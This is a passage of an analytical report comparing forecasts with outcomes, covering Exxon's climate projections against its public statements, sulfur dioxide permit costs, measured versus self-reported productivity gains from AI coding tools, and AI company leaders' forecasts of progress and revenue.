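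The 16 projections are weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be. Seven came from a single model built in 1985, and the researchers checked all 16 against the same temperature record, so they could easily be right or wrong together. The first test also favors vague forecasts, because a wide range is more likely to overlap the measurements. Both graphs that failed it had no range. The earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated warming so much that it did worse than assuming none. The comparison with academic models is the most useful result, because it applies the same scoring method to projections by scientists outside the oil industry.

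The researchers had interests of their own. Two had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil company shares. Supran and colleagues also received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has criticized ExxonMobil. But their result is fairly easy to check because the documents are public and the scoring follows the earlier study of academic models.

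### What the company said in public

Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, and most of the public statements that Supran and colleagues quote come from the combined company.

| Subject | The company's scientists | The company in public |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the planet was heading for an ice age | 1977: carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years | 2001: a press release recalled that people in the 1970s were worried about global cooling |
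| When human-caused warming would be detectable | 1979–85: around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: scientific uncertainty still limited any objective judgment of the human role |
| The effect of more carbon dioxide | 1982: 600 parts per million would bring 1.3°C more warming than 450 | 2015: chief executive Rex Tillerson said the difference was unknown because "the models simply are not that good" |

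The internal memos are much older than the public statements, but the company is unlikely to have changed its mind in between. Its scientists published papers in 1997 and 2003 that still projected warming. In 1999, Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said that such projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". An internal memo from 1988 had already recommended emphasizing the uncertainty of the science.

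ExxonMobil's claim was about uncertainty, and it published no competing forecast that could be checked for accuracy. But its scientists had estimated the uncertainty. Their projections had a margin of error of about 21%, compared with 16% for academics, and neither range came close to including zero warming. The company's scientists were therefore somewhat less certain than academics about how much the planet would warm, but no less certain that it would.

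When the study appeared, ExxonMobil replied that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" draw the wrong conclusions. It pointed to a New York judge who ruled in its favor in 2019 and praised its staff's diligence. The case concerned whether the company had misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. The judge did not assess the company's projections or its statements about climate science.

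A better defense is that Exxon did not keep its projections secret. Five of the 12 documents are published papers, and the most accurate projection, with a skill score of 99%, appeared in a 1985 US Department of Energy book that any climate scientist could have read. But few voters, investors or members of Congress read technical books on climate modeling, and the company told them something else in its advertisements and interviews.

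### The price of cutting a ton of sulfur dioxide

Coal-fired power stations emit sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress ordered their owners to cut these emissions to about half of the 1980 level. The government gave each power station permits, each allowing one ton of emissions, and let the owners trade them. A company that could cut a ton for less than the price of a permit would profit by doing so and selling the permit. The price therefore gave outsiders a rough measure of the cost of cutting another ton.

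In 1997 Carol Browner, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that industry had first projected a cost of $1,500 a ton and that permits were selling for less than $100. By those figures, the projection would have been more than fifteen times too high. Public Utilities Fortnightly (1998) reports that Browner used the comparison to justify stricter limits on soot and ozone, and that a White House official made a similar comparison to promote a climate plan.

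Browner's comparison is misleading. Smith, Platt and Ellerman report in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions* (1998) that the early estimates for the complete program were $225 to $500 a ton and that none exceeded $1,000. The industry also had a stake in this argument, since its trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, partly supported their work. But Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues also rejected the comparison in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (2000). Browner attributed the $1,500 figure to "industry" without naming a company or a study.

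| Estimate | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|
| Industry forecast, according to Browner | 1,500 |
| Early forecasts for the complete program, according to Smith and colleagues | 225–500 |
| 1990 forecast for the first phase, by the consultancy ICF | 199–226 |
| Cost of the last ton cut in 1995, by a later estimate | 180 |
| Average cost in the first phase, according to Smith and colleagues | about 200 |
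| Price of a permit in 1997 | 75–100 |

Permits cost less than cutting emissions partly because companies could save them for later. The program covered only the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995, and almost all large fossil-fuel plants from 2000. Many companies cut more than they had to in the early years, which left a temporary surplus of permits. A company that expects to pay $300 to cut a ton in ten years and wants an 8% annual return would pay no more than $139 for a permit today. So a permit price of about $100 in 1997 is consistent with companies expecting cuts to cost much more in 2007.

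Harrington and colleagues cite a fairer comparison by the economist Dallas Burtraw, in which the forecast price was $250, twice the actual price of about $125. ICF's forecast for the first phase was only 11% to 26% above the later estimate.

### Why the cuts were cheap

Much of the saving came from cheaper rail transport. Coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana contains little sulfur and is cheap to mine, but most coal-fired plants are far to the east. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) explain in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railroads set their own prices. The cost of carrying this coal to power stations in the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Sulfur dioxide emissions from the plants in the program were already falling before it began, and the railroad laws caused about a third of the reductions in its early years.

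Forecasters could have foreseen some of this, because freight prices had been falling for a decade when Congress passed the law. They had less warning of the engineering improvements. Harrington and colleagues report that engineers had expected plants built for high-sulfur coal to burn a mixture with at most 5% low-sulfur coal, but some could burn 40%. Scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the exhaust gas, caught about 95% of it, not the expected 80% to 85%, and broke down less often than expected. Carlson and colleagues estimate that over the decade before 1995, cheaper fuel lowered the cost of cutting a ton of sulfur dioxide by about $200, and technical improvements lowered it by almost $50.

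Some older forecasts were for a different bill. A 1983 bill would have forced the 50 dirtiest plants to install scrubbers, at an estimated cost of $7.9 billion to $11.5 billion a year. The 1990 law let companies choose how to cut emissions, and later estimates put its cost at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. A forecast that assumed mandatory scrubbers could have been accurate for the 1983 bill but far too high for the 1990 law.

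Economists, who had recommended permit trading for years, also seem to have overestimated how much it would save. Carlson and colleagues predicted that trading would eventually save $784 million a year compared with a uniform limit on every plant. Chan (2014), in *An Evaluation of the U.S. Acid Rain Program*, put the saving at only $265 million to $380 million.

### Regulators overestimate costs too

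Regulators often overestimate what their rules will cost, even though they benefit when the rules look cheap. In their published study of 28 rules, Harrington and colleagues found that agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of only three.

Several habits push agencies' cost estimates up, even if nobody intends to mislead. A regulator must often show that a rule is feasible with existing equipment, so it prices that equipment and ignores whatever engineers may invent later. In 1986 no factory could make the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially, but by the early 1990s most new American cars used it in their air conditioners instead of an ozone-depleting chemical. Agencies also tend to soften a rule after estimating its cost, without updating the estimate. Companies complain about estimates that are too low, but nobody has much reason to complain about ones that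 are too high, so officials correct mainly the low ones.

Companies sometimes spend less on a rule than regulators expected because they don't fully comply with it. The US workplace safety regulator expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million on limiting fumes from coke ovens, but a survey found that they had spent $5 million to $7 million, and incomplete compliance explained much of the difference. Across the rules of the two main federal agencies, the estimated cost per unit of pollution avoided was about as likely to be too low as too high. Estimates were more consistently too high for programs that used prices or permits, which gave companies the most freedom to find cheap solutions.

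The sample may exaggerate the problem. It includes only rules whose cost somebody studied afterwards, and eight of the 25 in the draft used market incentives, which economists especially like to study. Ackerman, an economist at Tufts University, notes that the White House budget office claimed the opposite, that costs were more often underestimated.

Agency estimates are also an imperfect control because agencies get much of their cost data from the companies they regulate, so an exaggerated industry figure can enter the government's estimate. Direct comparisons suggest that industry's forecasts are less accurate than agencies'. In 1980 the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that the EPA's forecasts of spending on pollution equipment ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

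The gap was wider for California's limits on car emissions. In 1994 the state's air regulator predicted that the necessary technology would add $114 to the cost of a car, while an industry estimate put it at $788. In 1998 the regulator's own survey put the actual cost at $83. The regulator had overestimated by about a third and industry by a factor of more than nine. The regulator had an interest in a low result, and studies of these rules disagree about which indirect costs to count, but these effects would have to be enormous to close the gap between industry's estimate and the actual cost.

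The effect of incentives on forecasts is clearer when governments want to spend money. Harrington and colleagues describe a study of eight American cities in which officials seeking federal grants for rail lines greatly underestimated construction costs and overestimated the number of passengers. Similarly, The American Prospect reports that forecasts have usually overestimated the cost of cutting emissions and underestimated the cost of cleaning up existing pollution. Unforeseen inventions should lower both costs, so they probably don't explain the difference.

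Industry's resistance can also make its forecasts look less accurate than they were. If a company warns that a rule will be ruinously expensive and lawmakers postpone it for several years, engineers have time to find cheaper ways to comply. The rule then costs much less than the company said, although the forecast might have been nearly right if the rule had taken effect immediately.

### What a company knows, publishes and argues

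Companies make forecasts for their own planning, for publication in journals, and for arguments with lawmakers or the public, and the consequences of an error differ in each case. Exxon's corporate planning department produced its 1982 warming projection, and an error in it would have misled the company's own managers. Its scientists' papers had to satisfy reviewers and colleagues outside the company. A chief executive who tells an interviewer that the science is unsettled faces neither check, and the company may profit if regulation is delayed as a result. Exxon's memos and papers agreed with each other, but its public arguments contradicted both.

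The electricity companies' private forecasts are mostly unknown, so we can't tell whether the companies that warned of very high costs believed their own warnings. One clue is that in 1993 the Electric Power Research Institute, which the companies fund, forecast a permit price of $273 if trading went well, less than a fifth of the $1,500 that Browner attributed to industry. The law had passed by then, so the lower forecast could reflect that there was less to gain from a high number, or that forecasters knew exactly what the law required.

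Private forecasts can be wrong. NASA's managers used their figure of 1 in 100,000 inside the agency as well as outside it, and Boeing's engineers recorded their mistaken assumptions about pilots in internal documents. Exxon's memos are also an unusual sample, because journalists and lawyers look hardest for documents that contradict what a company has said. They search less at companies whose private and public forecasts agree, so nobody knows how common Exxon's behavior is in the oil industry or among AI companies, which also choose much of what they disclose.

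## Reported and measured gains in speed from AI tools

Exxon's scientists could eventually compare their projections with measured temperatures. A programmer who says an AI tool saved her an hour has no such check, because nobody did the same task without the tool. AI companies and their customers still often judge AI's effect on productivity by asking the people who use it. The answers influence which tools firms buy, how many people they plan to hire and, at AI companies, how dangerous they think a new model is. In a careful test in 2025, people were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower, although describing past work should be easier than forecasting.

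### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a study by METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had about 1.1 million lines of code.

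Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour and recorded their screens. The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

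| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

Using the tools barely changed the programmers' opinion of them. The experts forecast less accurately than the programmers, although they had seen a description of the trial and could earn up to $50 or $100 for a good forecast. Some of the experts worked at leading AI companies, but the economists, who were mainly academics, were just as far off, so a commercial interest in AI can't explain the error.

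The size of the slowdown is uncertain. The tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average, but they happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for this gives a slowdown of 19%. METR (2026) puts the plausible range at 2% to 39% longer. Even at 2%, the programmers' estimate of a 20% saving would have been 22 percentage points too optimistic.

The programmers also timed their own work, so the measured figure is partly a self-report. But they only had to record how long a task had taken, whereas estimating AI's effect required them to imagine how long the same task would have taken without it. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, with or without AI. In the terms used earlier for the ten software firms, they had ranking ability and a large bias.

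The recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

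The researchers warned against generalizing from their result. The programmers already knew their projects so well that AI could add little to their knowledge, and the projects were large and old, with strict quality standards. Someone starting a small program from scratch might have gained a lot from the same tools.

Google's own trial had a different result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested three AI features on 96 of the company's engineers and found that they spent about 21% less time on a complex task, though the range of uncertainty was wide. Google sells AI, but random assignment kept the engineers' opinions of it from biasing the comparison. Google did choose the task, much as a drug company chooses the rival drug in its trial. That choice matters a great deal. An earlier experiment by other researchers, described by Becker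 and colleagues, found a 56% time saving when programmers built a very simple web server. Many such programs were probably in the AI models' training data.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The range for the returning programmers runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and the range for the new ones from 15% less to 9% more, so both include no effect.

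METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably deterred others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

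Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and nine hours on each of the other three. This cuts the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the programmer submits only the first seven, METR will measure a saving of 10%, however carefully it randomizes the tasks.

Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, the measured average time without AI will be too short. Some programmers ran several AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) and did unrelated work while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long each task took.

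The first trial had a milder version of the same problem. One participant, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, had also held back important or daunting tasks. The programmer could believe that AI had slowed the work a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of the newer models, and thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

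METR thinks that programmers in early 2026 were probably gaining more from AI than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. The first trial, in which programmers using the tools of early 2025 overestimated their gain by 39 percentage points, therefore can't be used to correct newer self-reports. Nobody has a comparable figure for current tools, and the people who report the largest gains are also the least willing to be tested.

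### More code, somewhat more software

Company records avoid some of these difficulties, because they cover everyone and nobody has to give up AI, but someone has to decide what to count. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per engineer per month.

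*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company reached its target in the tenth month. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Not all of that increase came from AI. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Two other methods gave only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. The company could truthfully announce that output doubled during its AI program, but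 a reader who credited AI with the whole increase would overestimate its effect by a factor of at least two.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so these engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, as engineers with a numerical target may do. New features and bug fixes grew at least as fast as routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

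The gains were very uneven. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Productive people may use AI more, so heavy use may not have caused the whole difference. AI raised output by 44% in code the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older code. The 12% gain could be due to chance. This pattern fits METR's first trial, in which the projects were on average ten years old.

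Some of the work moved to the people who check code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Developers undid accepted changes no more often than before, which is reassuring, although they could only undo mistakes that someone had noticed.

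The company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favorable case because it paid for unlimited use of the tools, so they treat its gains as an upper bound. Their evidence is more independent than most in this field, because the company supplied its logs but took no part in the analysis.

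Pull requests still measure activity rather than the finished software customers pay for. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who used AI with similar developers who did not, and counted their commits, or saved changes to a program. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work with the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

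The increase shrank at each step towards a product. MIT's Sloan business school reports that the same developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise correspondingly.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the "weak link" hypothesis, that work can go no faster than the steps that still depend on people. If a team's programmers write 2.8 times as much code but its testers can check only 1.3 times as much as before, the team will release about 1.3 times as much. The researchers estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work is 0.25. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms would raise the ratio of AI to human work by only about 2.5%, because they need both.

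The downloads are a weaker test than the releases because people have limited time for apps, so total use might stay flat even if every app got better. Some of the extra code may also lead to releases later, or improve existing programs in ways these counts miss. But an AI company that reports how much more code its customers write is measuring the step where the gain is largest.

### Finance chiefs' two answers

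Most managers have neither a randomized trial nor a log of pull requests, so they have to estimate. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 financial executives and got two estimates of effectively the same thing from each.

They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. The average answer for 2025 was a gain of 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment, and calculated a second figure:

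implied productivity growth = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment

A firm that credits AI with 1% more revenue and 0.5% fewer staff has an implied gain of 1.5%. The average implied gain for 2025 was 0.6%, a third of the gain the same group of executives had stated.

The executives may have reported the gains honestly. If AI lets a clerk finish in four days what used to take five, an executive can truthfully report higher productivity, but the gain won't appear in revenue or employment figures unless the firm sells more or employs fewer people. Workers may also spend the saved time learning the tools or improving quality in ways that customers don't yet pay for. Baslandze and colleagues think that delays and unmeasured quality explain most of the gap between reported and measured gains.

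The way the survey recorded answers may have widened the gap. Executives chose from ranges, and the researchers counted "1 to 5%" as 3% and "little to no change" as zero. A firm whose output per worker rose by 1% and whose revenue rose by 0.9% would therefore have a stated gain of 3% and an implied gain of zero. The averages also depend on a minority of firms, since at least half stated no gain for 2025 and at least three-quarters had no implied gain. But the researchers got similar results when they converted the ranges into numbers in other ways.

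If delay is the main reason, revenue should catch up. The executives expected an implied gain of 1.8% in 2026, the same as the gain they had stated for 2025, and Baslandze and colleagues see this as a sign of a lag. But the two figures are a forecast and a self-report from the same questionnaire. The executives also expected their stated gain to rise to 3.0%, so the gap between stated and implied gains would be as wide as in 2025.

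In a March 2026 version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues called the smaller figure "measured" productivity. Executives supplied this figure too, so it isn't an outcome in the sense used here. A finance chief can look up the firm's revenue, and this survey's respondents forecast theirs well, but company accounts don't record how much of it AI caused. The second figure is more useful mainly because executives have to say where the gain went.

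### AI companies on their own speed

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, and Anthropic has often asked its staff the question METR put to its programmers, which is how much AI speeds up their work. In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), 132 of the company's engineers and researchers estimated an average productivity gain of about 50%, up from 20% a year earlier.

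Anthropic has also used staff surveys in its system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that it publishes with its models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it surveyed 18 staff, mainly its heaviest users of Claude Code. Their median estimate was that the model had doubled their productivity. The average was much higher because a few gave very large figures. None thought the model could do the whole job of a junior researcher, and Anthropic counted this as evidence that it had not reached a threshold for stricter safety precautions.

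The estimate of productivity deserves less trust than the answer about whether a model can do a colleague's entire job. It requires staff to imagine working without AI, which METR's programmers did badly. If Anthropic resembles the company that He and colleagues studied, the estimate also comes from the people who probably gain most, so it can't represent the whole staff. Whether a model can do a colleague's job is easier to judge, because staff can see what happens when they hand work over. Still, only 18 people answered, and they have a financial interest in the company because they work for it and own part of it, or hope to.

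Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave more weight to records in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), from the news site Decrypt, reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

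AI was doing far more of the coding over the same period. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, and that the share of code changes in which it did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. This resembles what Demirer and colleagues found outside the laboratory, where the amount of code rose much more than the output it was meant to produce.

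On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict the report. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster schedule. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process could run without people. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

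Both statements could be true. Three of those four models came out after Argon, so he may have been describing a change that the October report was too early to show. Releasing models more often also doesn't necessarily mean improving them faster. AI can be a major factor even without acceleration. Suppose each new model takes twice as much experimental work as the last, and AI lets the same staff do twice as much. The models will arrive at the old pace, but without AI they would have taken twice as long.

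The October finding is better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's remark because it rests on an index that the company had tracked over time and can report again next year. Kavukcuoglu gave no amount, starting date or estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can check his claim. Neither statement went against the company's interests, though. A safety report that finds little speed-up gives a company less reason to take costly precautions, and an interview about rapid self-improvement may please investors in a year when Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure.

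Outsiders can test the released models to judge whether they are improving faster. To learn how much of the improvement AI caused, they would need internal logs like those He and colleagues obtained from a software company. They would need them soon, because that comparison depended on employees who did not use AI. Only 36 of them were left after the last new model in the study, and there may be almost none at a laboratory where AI does most of the work on 91% of code changes.

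## AI company leaders' forecasts of progress, revenue and jobs

Kavukcuoglu's remark about self-improving AI included no amount or date, but leaders of AI companies have made other forecasts with both. They have said when AI would write most code, do office work and become smarter than any person, and some of those dates have passed. They have usually expected new AI abilities too early, though most people with nothing to sell were further off because they expected them too late. Most of the leaders' warnings about jobs are for dates that have not arrived yet.

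### Todd's scoring

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The forecasts came from superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events), the public, AI experts, company leaders and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it by less. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

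Todd's clearest example is FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and estimated that AI would solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more bullish than most of the panel. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

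Revenue also grew faster than outsiders expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. (Annualized revenue is the sales of a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year.) Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

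Todd is not a neutral judge. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI, and he argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* (March 2025) that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within five years. One reader objected to that argument, saying that company leaders' statements were a weak guide and that outside experts expected such AI decades later. Todd's finding that AI was not overhyped supports a view he already held, but he also lists his own misses, and anyone can check the benchmark scores.

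The misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The same few models raised the scores on every test, so anyone who underestimated those models would have been wrong on every test. Todd's verdict on company leaders is also generous. If something forecast to happen in six months takes 18, it has taken three times as long as predicted, which is a large error for anyone who planned around the forecast.

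### What other scorecards found

Forecasters without Todd's views erred in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament that rewarded accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both groups underestimated AI. They overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were not cautious about all inventions.

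The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the panel that Todd joined, so the panel's results are not a separate check on his. In the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of that forecast.

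One group of outsiders did predict the benchmarks well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made about a year ahead for the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, too high for a test of fixing software bugs and too low for a hacking test. Those who expected human-level AI soonest scored no better than the others.

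Even these enthusiasts forecast only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion; the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19 billion, far short of the $30.4 billion the companies reached.

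| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September | Todd |
| Hacking test (Cybench), end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Software bugs fixed (SWE-Bench Verified), end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
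| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Todd |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 421 volunteers | 2% | about 0.6% | Epoch AI |

Some outsiders expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own research and overtaking people within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 75%, progress predicted to take 12 months would take 16. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38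 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its own forecasts each year. It counts 33 of its 69 forecasts as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. It did best on companies' products and adoption, with 75% of the possible credit, and worst on geopolitics and investment, with 38% each. Those two categories had only four forecasts each, so one more success in either would have raised its score by 25 points. The report attributes most of its misses to timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that within a year someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which happened later than that.

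Sceptics have also made wrong forecasts. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by the programmer Dan Luu, checks the predictions of Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry. In 2024 Zitron said that Meta was a dying company, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. He also said that someone at Google should lose his job for forecasting 500 million users of Gemini, its AI assistant. Gemini reached 750 million, though Google had some control over that number because it could promote Gemini to people who already used its other products.

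Luu says he has no financial interest in AI beyond ordinary index funds. He had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions, checked them against the original posts and dropped the untestable ones. His result covers only Zitron, whom he chose because people cite him so often, so it can't show how sceptics in general have done. It does show that commentators, like company leaders, have a reason to exaggerate, since sounding certain can gain them readers.

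### Whose revenue, and counted how

OpenAI's forecast of its revenue was too high, although outsiders' forecasts for the industry were too low. According to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal forecast, which implies that it had forecast about $62 billion. The figures come from anonymous sources, and OpenAI would not explain how it calculates them.

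The combined total also mixes two ways of counting revenue. In September 2026, news outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this figure was meant to match Anthropic's method. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which gives $50 billion.

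The superforecasters' forecast was probably too low even after accounting for this difference. OpenAI's method gives a figure 29% smaller than Anthropic's method. If the same reduction applied to Anthropic's $65 billion, its revenue would be about $46 billion and the two companies' total would be about $96 billion. That is still above the $90 billion forecast for the end of the year, though by much less than the usual total is.

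### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a widely quoted forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it. He added that programmers would still decide what a program should do. The first deadline passed in September 2025.

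Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, tested the forecast a month later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by counting only his own company's code, but whether the forecast was right still depended on which of that code was included.

| Code counted | AI's share, October 2025 | Had the forecast come true? |
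|---|---|---|
| All professional software | Probably lower than at Anthropic | No |
| Lines that Anthropic's staff added to shared code | About 50% | No |
| The same, for a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone ran once | Nearer 90% than 50% | Perhaps |

Redwood Research's estimates draw partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them. Amodei's public defense of his forecast was imprecise. In September he said that AI wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several of its customers. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Many news reports carried only the first answer. Redwood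 notes that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his forecast had come true and that AI was advancing quickly, and it puts more trust in the specific claims in Anthropic's system cards.

The miss is weak evidence of how well Amodei forecasts. Redwood interprets his words as giving about a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months, and a well-calibrated forecaster who says 65% is wrong 35% of the time. Redwood expected it to take nine to 15 months, which fits Todd's rule.

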